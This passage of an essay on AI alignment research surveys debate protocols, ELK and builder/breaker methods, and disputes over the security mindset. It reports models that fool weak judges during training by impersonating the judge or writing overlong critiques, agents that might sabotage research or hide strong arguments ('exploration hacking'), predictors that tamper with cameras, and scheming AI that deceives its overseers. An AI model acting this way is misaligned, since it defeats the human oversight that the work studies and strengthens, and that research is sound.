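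They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. The later fixes start from much the same two cases.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with the problem by making Alice write out all her reasoning in steps that a person could check. Bob can then check the steps and point to one that she got wrong, and a person has to judge only that step. If an AI system drafts a contract, for example, a human rater needs to read only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

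The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In the simplest version, if solving the problem takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a problem that takes a million steps, that is about 20 million, ignoring constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extended the proof to human judgements that vary at random, and checked their main theorem for that case with the proof-checking program Lean.

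The drawback is that the written argument may be too long for the AI to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can happen when an AI system reaches an answer in a few steps that no person could follow and has to write out a version that a person could check. The 2018 game avoided this problem by exploring only one branch of the argument.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

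*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to exploring one branch, but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely the parts are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the part she picked, until a person judges the last one. In each round Alice can earn a reward in proportion to Bob's error. The protocol measures that error by comparing his earlier estimate with his new ones or, at the end, with the person's judgement.

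Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one range does, but not which. He can say that each of her claims is 99% likely to be true and that they can't all be true. Alice can earn much only by finding an estimate that is badly wrong, and she doesn't know where the factor is either. The range she picks almost certainly has no factor, so Bob's estimate is wrong by one percentage point and she earns very little.

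A dishonest Bob could misuse this against a true claim by casting slight doubt on every part of it. Alice therefore needs an argument that slight doubts can't overturn, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

An argument whose 100 parts must all be true has a ρ of 100. Each part could be wrong 1% of the time and the conclusion could still be wrong every time, if no two parts were ever wrong at once. By contrast, suppose Alice argues that a drug works because most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. About a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong for her to lose that majority, so ρ is 4.

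Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer every question it raises. They also proved that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who defeats her on average, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol will therefore reject some true claims, which makes it less useful but not less safe. It is likely to reject mathematical proofs, because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program such as Lean check the mathematical parts of an argument instead.

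The guarantee has practical gaps. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method of constructing him needs the true answers, so nobody can use it to train one. The bound on his computation also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of parts, and for ten parts that is about a billion. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main proof, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

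The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do, but most don't. She must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66, so if Bob checks one at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about just one, but Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

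If each of Alice's parts has 99 parts of its own, and so on for five levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false part at the bottom level is about 1 in 1,000. A few thousand debates would probably expose the lie, whereas checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements. Bob only needs to choose parts with the right probabilities, which he can do without knowing Alice's strategy. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

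Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's judgements without any information about how they make them. To cover more kinds of argument, theorists will have to assume something about how people judge. The existing theorems already assume that the person who decides the last step gets it right, and only experiments can test that assumption.

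### Debates between language models

Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier ones. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, much as in the experiment with digits. When the debaters lacked that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

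Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends the answer without a critic. In three of five model pairings, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For example, Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points when it judged Gemini 3.1 Pro.

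Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds brought no measurable improvement over a single critique. In theory, debate's strength comes from repeated exchanges, so these tasks may not have tested what makes it promising.

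In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to debate, whereas the earlier researchers used models as they were. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its answers were right. With no critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

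The gain at the peak is small, but keeping it as training continues matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop. In early trials, the critic also found a new way to cheat. It wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long replies. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they think that training on debate will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a separate test, they trained critics using the true answers. These critics learned to tell good solutions from bad ones but were slow to learn how to convince the judge, so an honest debater may find the flaw and still lose.

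Carro and colleagues used people as judges in experiments with 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
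| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvement for people is encouraging, but 58% is still a poor basis for oversight, since random guessing would be right half the time. The starting figure was low partly because of the study's design, in which about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 46% to 65%, which supports a 2018 suggestion by Irving and colleagues for dealing with judges' biases.

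### What remains to be shown

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out what someone would have to establish before relying on debate. They imagined an AI company using an AI agent for its own research and worrying that the agent might sabotage the results. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs makes four main claims.

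| Claim | What could make it false | Evidence or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play well | They avoid trying some good arguments | Keep training Bob against a fixed Alice and see whether her reward falls |
| Debaters who play well are honest on nearly all questions | Obfuscated arguments, unstable arguments or biased judges | A proof for the protocol, and trial debates on questions with known answers |
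| The agent stays honest in use | Its work differs from its training | Continue debate training during use |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | The agent coordinates its errors | Keep it in an offline data centre, reset it regularly and debate each research paper several times |

Buhl and colleagues call the problem in the first row "exploration hacking". Training can reinforce only what a model tries. If a model never uses a strong counterargument, perhaps because it doesn't want people to know about it, training won't teach the model to use it. Both debaters could then appear to have stopped improving, although neither was playing its best. The proofs don't rule this out, because they describe what good players would do but don't show that training produces such players. Buhl and colleagues had several ideas for detecting the problem but no reliable method, and called this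 a major gap.

They concluded that the whole argument was "not that strong with current techniques", and it applies only where a few mistakes would do little harm. But the argument turns a vague doubt about whether debate works into separate questions, and researchers have since made progress on some of them. Li and colleagues removed the need to construct a special Bob for each Alice, and Kenton and colleagues showed how easily a model judge can reward the wrong debater. Researchers still did not know how often obfuscated arguments would arise in training.

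### Whether the 2020 objection came too late

Barnes and Christiano needed the rules of the 2018 game to make their objection, because the liar exploits the rule that makes the critic choose where to look. They didn't need a trained AI system, since people played every part. Someone could have raised the objection almost as soon as the proposal existed, and Barnes and Christiano credit Geoffrey Irving and others with noticing years earlier that the best play might need more computation than any debater had.

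The early warning seems to have had little effect, probably because nobody knew whether such cases would be common. Researchers learned that from the debates between people. If they had run those debates in 2018, they could have started on repairs about two years sooner, though some repairs might still have had to wait. For example, the proof for prover-estimator debate relies on a notion of indistinguishability that Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2021. But the simpler protocol of 2026 uses a mathematical idea that was in print by 2016, so a serious search in 2018 might have found the protocol much earlier.

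The objection would therefore have helped, and it would have fitted both the Arbital respondent's plan and Yudkowsky's. Training rewards Alice for winning, so if obfuscation wins, training itself can produce a dishonest debater, without an outside attacker or anyone intending harm. In the respondent's terms, that is a deal-breaker and should be dealt with first. The objection also gave later researchers a clear target, since Barnes and Christiano had already said that robust arguments might avoid the problem, and stability is a precise version of robustness.

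Other faults would probably have stayed hidden until someone trained a model. Theorists could guess that a judge would be biased, but Kenton and colleagues had to run the training to learn that a critic would exploit this judge's bias toward long replies, and that a word limit would prevent this.

The delay also did fairly little harm, because theorists could still change the rules of debate freely. RSA's faulty padding, by contrast, was already protecting web servers when Bleichenbacher broke it. However, according to Li and colleagues, developers have already used a method related to debate to train models in mathematics, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

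## Eliciting latent knowledge, where objections start on the first day

Debate between AI systems helps only if a person can eventually understand the point that settles it. Christiano came to think that the worst difficulties would remain even if debate worked, because an AI system may learn things that are impractical to explain to a person. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, which, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), has a reputation for unusually theoretical work. He and his colleagues tried to break each idea as soon as they had it, and rejected it if they could describe one consistent situation in which it would fail. If Christiano wrote the Arbital comment that advised starting unconservatively, he seems to have reversed his position.

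### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system includes a predictor, a neural network that takes the video from a camera so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video this model expects people to rate highly.

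The system can get a good video by stopping a thief or by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and people would rate both videos highly. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the faked video correctly unless its calculations somewhere took account of the picture. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The knowledge is latent because the predictor produces only a video, which doesn't show the tampering.

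The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought that was sensible but not enough, since a more capable system might find plans that fool every camera, and the owner would be in a permanent contest with their own machine. They wanted instead to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

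The obvious way to train a reporter is to use people's answers to questions about simple cases, where they can be sure of the truth, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. But at least two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One is a direct translator, which reports where the diamond is according to the predictor's calculations, and another is a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe.

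| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can't reliably label hidden thefts, so the training data include only cases in which the two reporters agree. If someone mislabels a hidden theft, the error favours the human simulator, which makes the same mistake.

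### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues organised their work as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training could produce a bad reporter and how that reporter would work. The builder may reply that the situation is impossible or that training would still produce the honest reporter. If the reply fails, the builder has to propose something else.

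The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. In the usual test case, the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a map of facts joined by probabilities. These facts could range from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. Nobody at ARC expected a real neural network to be so tidy, but a network might reason this way about some things. The researchers also doubted that a method that failed on a tidy system would work on a messy one.

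The breaker must choose a question with a clear answer and show that the predictor has the information to answer it correctly. That way, the players don't have to argue about what it means for a machine to know something.

One proposal was to have a person run the vault and try to fool other people. This operator knows what happened, so they can label cases that observers get wrong. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

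The breaker answered with a more thorough human simulator, one that checks for all 100 weaknesses as an extremely patient person would. It detects weakness 9 and does as well in training as the direct translator. But it would miss an attack that depends on physics no person understands, such as corrupting the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

The builder therefore proposed teaching people more. AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate, would help the operator learn what the predictor had learned, so that the training data could include those attacks too. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest and capable. The breaker objected that explaining what a network has learned might take much more computation than training it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take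 far less computation to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Developers might then have only enough computation to teach people part of what the predictor knows. A reporter limited to that part would pass every test in training, which made the objection a deal-breaker in the Arbital respondent's terms.

Since better data had not separated the two reporters, the builder turned to how they compute their answers. In one example, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later tears. If the predictor processes events in order, an honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor reaches the theft, but a human simulator needs the later result of whether the camera will see the tear. The builder therefore proposed penalising reporters that rely on results from late in the predictor's calculations.

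The breaker then imagined a more careful thief, who rigs the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal anything. At that point the predictor has computed that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A bad reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it establishes that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so. It answers sooner than the honest reporter, so it receives a smaller penalty.

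The builder also tried other ideas, such as penalising complicated reporters, and the breaker found a counterexample to each. Christiano and colleagues still thought they were making progress. They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favours the direct translator, and several of their techniques now seemed to do this in the simplest cases. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Other people soon sent in ideas. LessWrong's page *Alignment Research Center* lists a post by Christiano, dated 31 December 2021, with counterexamples to some of them.

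### Whether this contradicts the earlier advice

Christiano had explained his approach to research earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*. He would reject a proposal if he could tell any plausible story in which it cost too much to compete or led an AI system to deceive its developers and resist correction. He thought this standard could make research easier, because thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and a method that has to work everywhere can be tested on simple, extreme examples. A method that survived would also not depend on guesses about what future AI will look like. The report on latent knowledge adds that researchers may have little time to find a new method if an old one stops working.

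The stories had to stand up to criticism too. Christiano objected to one of his own proposals by imagining an AI that predicts the world by simulating its atoms. He noticed that this was impossible, since the computer would have to simulate itself. He replaced the atoms with a cruder model that would still be unfamiliar to people, and decided that the objection held.

The earlier advice and the 2021 method lead to different conclusions about human feedback, Christiano's first example in 2021. He describes a system much like the SmartVault, explains how it could learn to fake the camera's view, and concludes that human feedback can't handle the worst plausible case. If he had used that standard in 2017 to decide what to build, he might not have developed RLHF.

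But he used it to decide what to look for on paper. He wanted theoretical and applied work to proceed in parallel, partly because he saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. Even if theory produced a good algorithm, he expected the practical work to cost orders of magnitude more than the theory. His standard also covered excessive cost, so his breaker looked for deal-breakers as well as security problems. By 2021 he thought several of the main ideas in alignment looked practical, and it was at roughly that point that the Arbital respondent had planned to move towards the security mindset.

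Christiano also compared his method to the beginning of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn part of a secret and only gradually turned those stories into definitions such as semantic security. Lipton's objection to a scheme for playing poker by telephone, which led Goldwasser and Micali to that definition, fits this description. The comparison gives early objections a larger role than the Arbital comment did, but Lipton could only make his objection after someone had proposed a scheme.

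### Which test to run first

The simplest way to reconcile the two positions is to compare how long the work takes. Finding a counterexample on paper may take an afternoon, while hardening a built system can take years.

A standard rule for ordering tests makes this exact. Suppose a project has to pass two tests, and failing either one ends it. One test costs *a* and has a chance *f* of ending the project, while the other costs *b* and has a chance *g*. If researchers start with the test that costs *a*, they pay for the other only when the project passes, so the expected cost is

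*a* + (1 − *f*)*b*

In the opposite order, the expected effort is *b* + (1 − *g*)*a*. Subtracting one total from the other shows that starting with *a* takes less effort on average whenever *a*/*f* is less than *b*/*g*. Researchers should therefore start with the test that has the lowest ratio of effort to the chance that an idea fails it. They can order a longer list by comparing neighbouring tests in the same way.

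Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing whether an idea is viable takes 4 months and the idea has a 30% chance of passing. Dividing the time by the 70% chance of failure gives a ratio of 4 ÷ 0.7, or about 5.7. The table compares this with the ratios for a short objection and a long programme of hardening.

| Other test | Chance of passing | Cost ÷ chance of failure | Expected cost if it goes first | Expected cost if viability goes first |
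|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection, 2 months | 50% | 4 | 4.0 months | 4.6 months |
| Hardening, 12 months | 20% | 15 | 12.8 months | 7.6 months |

The objection should come before the viability test, and the hardening should come after the test. A 12-month test could never go first here, because its ratio of months to the chance of finding a fatal flaw would be 12 even if it were certain to find one. But an objection that takes a week should go first if it has more than about a 4% chance of being fatal. A researcher following this rule could spend the first day looking for counterexamples and still leave most of the hardening until later, as both the Arbital respondent and Christiano recommended.

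The rule relies on several assumptions:

- Researchers run one test at a time, and know roughly what each costs and how likely it is to end the project.
- The order doesn't change the costs or the chances.
- A failed test correctly shows that the project is hopeless.
- Failures teach nothing that helps with the next project.

The history of the Internet contradicts the assumption about order, because the old protocols became much more difficult to harden once thousands of networks depended on them. The rule also counts only the researchers' time, so it can't justify releasing a product before anyone has hardened it.

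Researchers clearly learned from failures in ARC's game, where each counterexample shaped the next proposal. A test that researchers can learn a lot from should come earlier than its ratio suggests. This supports looking for counterexamples on paper, but it also supports building things, as the early experiments with human feedback showed. It is harder to judge whether a failed test shows that a project is hopeless, and alignment researchers have disagreed about this.

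### Objections that may drive out good ideas

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, recommended the game as a form of cooperation. The builder and the breaker both want a plan that works, but each takes responsibility for a different kind of mistake. Demski also relaxed the standard by letting the builder claim only that a plan will probably work, which an unlikely counterexample doesn't refute. Suppose the plan needs at least one coin to land heads. The objection that they might all land tails may be worrying with ten coins, but not with billions.

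Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that the game encourages people to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was a network trained first by imitation and prediction, then rewarded for approaching diamonds but not other objects. The breaker warns that it may learn to pursue the reward itself, like the agent in Hay's objection to AIXI. Turner thought this depended on details such as which concepts the network had when the first rewards arrived. If it had a concept of diamonds but no detailed picture of its own training, the rewards might teach it to pursue diamonds. Experiments could narrow the uncertainty, but in his experience people heard the objection, concluded that simple reinforcement learning was hopeless, and started designing something complicated to avoid a danger that might never arise.

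Demski answered that the builder can make this argument or run the experiment. A counterexample should make researchers less optimistic about an approach but not rule it out, and they should return to it if the alternatives look worse. People who treat every objection as final are playing the game badly. Demski admitted a bias against experiments of this kind, because it is hard to find out what lies over the next hill "by only checking things on this side of the hill". A very large network might contain the beginnings of both motives before training, which would then have to select between them.

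Turner partly conceded, saying he had not distinguished the ideal game from the way he remembered people playing it, and that the version Demski described seemed productive. They still disagreed about whether training would favour the harmless motive because it is simpler. Demski said a measure of simplicity that reliably favoured that motive would come close to solving the problem, but nobody had yet found a convincing one.

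Turner's criticism applies more strongly to the 2021 report than to Demski's version of the game, because the report lets the breaker win with an improbable case. Christiano and colleagues rejected simple training on easy questions after showing that it *could* produce a human simulator, though they said it wasn't obvious which reporter the training would find. That is reasonable for someone who wants a guarantee, but a developer who has to choose a method next year would want to know how likely the training is to produce a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged this drawback, saying that its approach let it consider many ideas quickly but might completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

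### Mistakes in the right direction

Adam Shimi, who worked at Conjecture, an alignment start-up, thought researchers should look at weak ideas more generously. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, he wrote that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal, but that the field was still making progress. He took the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Their conjecture later became the route to proving Fermat's last theorem. Shimi's other examples include Copernicus, whose system at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. Shimi suggested asking what a weak idea could lead to, as well as what is wrong with it.

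One of Shimi's examples was ARC's work on latent knowledge. He disagreed with the constraints, the statement of the problem and every proposed solution, but valued the work because it had pushed other people to solve the problem, argue that it was impossible, or explain what it left out. This is a good defence of the report, but not of going easy on its proposals, since much of the discussion he admired consisted of attempted refutations.

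Commenters found weaknesses in the historical argument. One pointed out that many great ideas may have looked bad at first, but so did many bad ones, and asked whether anything had distinguished the two at the time. The same commenter noted that an idea in the history of science counts as a success if it turns out to be useful for anything, whereas alignment researchers need ideas that solve one particular problem. Another commenter warned that some problems have no solution, such as finding a general formula that uses roots to solve fifth-degree equations, and thought that at least a few researchers should try to prove alignment impossible. Shimi replied that he was open to such arguments.

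The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos made a more careful case for leniency. He thought critics should be gentle with a young research programme because it may take decades to start predicting new facts successfully. But he didn't want them to be gentle forever, and he counted it against a programme if its supporters only kept adjusting it to explain away failures.

Lakatos was writing about whole programmes, which contain many particular theories. ARC was severe with individual proposals but patient with its programme, so its method is compatible with his advice. Turner worries that a quick objection to one proposal will lead people to give up a whole class of them, such as everything that uses ordinary reinforcement learning. ARC's breakers aimed for objections of that kind because a counterexample that eliminates a whole category saves the most work, though it also does the most damage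 if the case it describes never occurs.

### What became of the problem

By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was trying a different approach to the diamond and the cameras. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes trying to recognise when the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond for an unusual reason, rather than training a reporter to answer questions. Ordinarily, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If researchers understood how the predictor arrives at that forecast, they might notice when it made the same forecast because of tampering. By October 2024, ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

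Other groups also took up the problem, including the research organisation EleutherAI. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* observes that researchers most often investigate what a model knows by asking it in some way.

In 2026 ARC is working mainly on the more general problem of predicting a neural network's behaviour from its internal numbers instead of by running it many times. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a million. A developer who tests it on 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. ARC hopes to estimate such a risk without observing a failure, and then train the model to reduce the estimate.

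*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a staff member of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) who doesn't speak for the whole organisation, explains ARC's main conjecture that for any type of network, there should be a method that uses the network's weights to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. ARC has an algorithm that beats random testing for one simple type of network, but only on average over networks with random weights. Training gives a network structure, and ARC has only rough ideas about how to find that structure and include it in the estimate. It doesn't fully understand a single substantial example.

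Worst-case objections still influence the plan. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from running it. If a model's workings could be hidden in its parameters in the same way, examining the finished model would be hopeless. ARC therefore intends to watch the model during training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

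ARC has made much less progress on the original problem. Work on detecting when a good result happens for the wrong reason is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the staff member could not say how it would work, although some colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has announced neither of the results that Christiano and colleagues hoped for in 2021: a solution that worked on paper, or a test case that defeated every method they could think of and made the problem look impossible.

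David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, also criticised the newer plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He argued that any method with a limited computing budget would need a way to divide it between explaining different parts of a model's behaviour, and that nobody knew how to do this. A later commenter replied that ARC's plan had become much more concrete and no longer seemed to require such a division.

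Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, after working on AI safety for the US government. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

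ARC can now test its ideas in a way that was impossible in 2021, because anyone can compare an estimate with the result of running the network. Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, announced a public contest to improve its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The results so far are modest. Someone replying on ARC's behalf under *Returning to ARC* admitted that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks. They said that explaining AlgZoo, a set of tiny networks for tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, would be a huge milestone.

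Christiano now thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016. He thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods. He describes ARC as a backup in case the usual methods fail. But according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November interview, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

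## How alignment differs from cryptography

The comparison with cryptography could mislead both sides of the Arbital dispute. An AI system in training may have no adversary, and alignment may be harder to define and test than encryption. The first serious failure may leave nobody able to try again, and AI may advance too fast to allow the kind of work that took cryptographers decades.

### Whether anyone is attacking

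Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that teaching an AI good values usually involves no clever opponent looking for flaws, so computer security is a poor guide to it. The laws that govern training, he says, are not "thinking back". A misaligned AI would be such an opponent, and Pope agrees that developers who had created one would need the security mindset. But he thinks research should concentrate on the earlier step of building an AI that doesn't exploit gaps in its instructions, where he sees enormous progress. He gives the example of the language model RoBERTa, which learned new tasks by finding superficial shortcuts in the examples when it had little training on general text. After more of that training, it tended to learn the linguistic rule that the examples were meant to teach.

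A critic replied that training is neutral but is still a search for a program that scores well on the developers' objective and data, and that this program may itself reason about the developers. The critic believes that most objectives would produce a misaligned system, so developers need the security mindset when they choose an objective. Pope and the critic agree that training isn't hostile and that a misaligned AI would be. They disagree about how often training produces a misaligned AI, a question that experiments can partly answer. The study of o3 gives the critic's view some support, because the model followed its grader more as training went on, but it doesn't show that o3 was working against anybody.

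In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, restated the critic's worry as a difference between useful and secure systems. A useful system does what its owner wants under ordinary conditions, while a secure one keeps doing so when something more capable than the owner tries to exploit it. Unlike a badly built bridge, a badly built AI might look for its own weaknesses and hide them until it could use them. Pace doubted that a little more insight into such a system would help. He imagined prison guards who start watching one office block and rewarding good work there. The guards get more useful work, but prisoners planning a tunnel dig it in the next block.

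A commenter answered that developers should try to avoid creating a powerful adversary, because defending against one is so difficult. They would still need a very reliable way to detect dangerous systems, but no system would be trying to defeat the detector until it had already missed one. Suppose it misses one dangerous system in 1,000, at random. If developers accidentally train 100 such systems, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. That is too high, but better engineering could reduce it. If a system understood the detector's weaknesses, the error rate from random tests would be a poor measure of the danger. The commenter's argument assumes that AI improves gradually, which gives developers time to notice early failures.

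Pope's distinction is therefore a stronger reason to postpone some defences against a scheming AI than to postpone looking for behaviour that training rewards by mistake. The program that learned to keep a Pong volley going forever was not scheming against anyone, but it still found an error in its reward model.

### Nearly right ideas

Cryptographers can usually say exactly what counts as a break, then write a program to attempt one. In an undated comment, a writer who knows public-key cryptography well warns that both steps may be much harder for alignment researchers. The archived copy doesn't name the writer, who appears to be Wei Dai, the developer of a widely used encryption library.

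The commenter accepts that an idea can look hopeless and still work after a lot of effort, as public-key cryptography did. But cryptographers needed decades to refine the idea of security and find schemes that achieved it, and attackers broke all the earliest deployed public-key schemes. Alignment could take even longer. The commenter thinks that having only a plausible idea "in the right neighborhood" by the time alignment matters might be worse than having none, because a company might feel safe enough to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, and others might invest less in other protections.

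The history is partly right. Cryptographers took 25 years to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to a correct proof for RSA with OAEP padding, although Rogaway's account suggests they could have moved faster. The claim about early products is too strong if it means their basic methods failed. Where Diffie identified the method an early product used, it was RSA or Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Cryptographers repaired both with longer numbers, padding and certificates.

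Whether a nearly right idea does harm depends on what people would have done without it. Flawed encryption usually left people better off if they would otherwise have sent plain text, but it may have left them worse off if they would otherwise have used a trusted courier. Christiano thought companies would have sold language models even without his early work on human feedback. If he was right, the imperfect method mostly reduced the harm, but if it persuaded companies to sell models sooner, the false-comfort argument applies.

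Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture made a related point about definitions in a written discussion with Christiano in December 2022. He thought concepts such as "intelligence" and "alignment" were too big to study directly, and that people are bad at breaking abstract ideas into manageable parts without many measurements to guide them. He saw a similar difficulty in psychology, sociology and philosophy.

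The difficulty of defining alignment is a real disadvantage, but cryptographers didn't start with good definitions either. Goldwasser and Micali found theirs after a flaw in a card game showed what the old requirement had missed. A good definition isn't enough either. Researchers have had an exact one for image classifiers for most of the field's history and still have no good defence. The lack of a good definition for alignment is a reason to expect slow progress and to distrust a method that has only passed the available tests, but not a reason to stop looking for methods until the definitions are ready.

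### A failure that nobody can repair

A company that finds a flaw in its encryption can install a new version. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that AI developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. He expects that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, but he thinks a failure on the first critical try would leave nobody alive to try again.

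Developers can test weaker systems first, and Yudkowsky agrees that they will learn from doing so. But he objects that a powerful system has options a weak one lacks, so some problems may appear only when it is too late. One such problem is a system that behaves well to deceive its developers. If deception arises about halfway through the sequence of problems, roughly half of the others will first appear after developers can no longer take good behaviour at face value. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict every dangerous one, reproduce it accurately, and find solutions that still worked on the real system.

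Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made their case to a wider public in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped explains that the title refers to any group that builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Lawfare's review objects that the book leaves three questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely.

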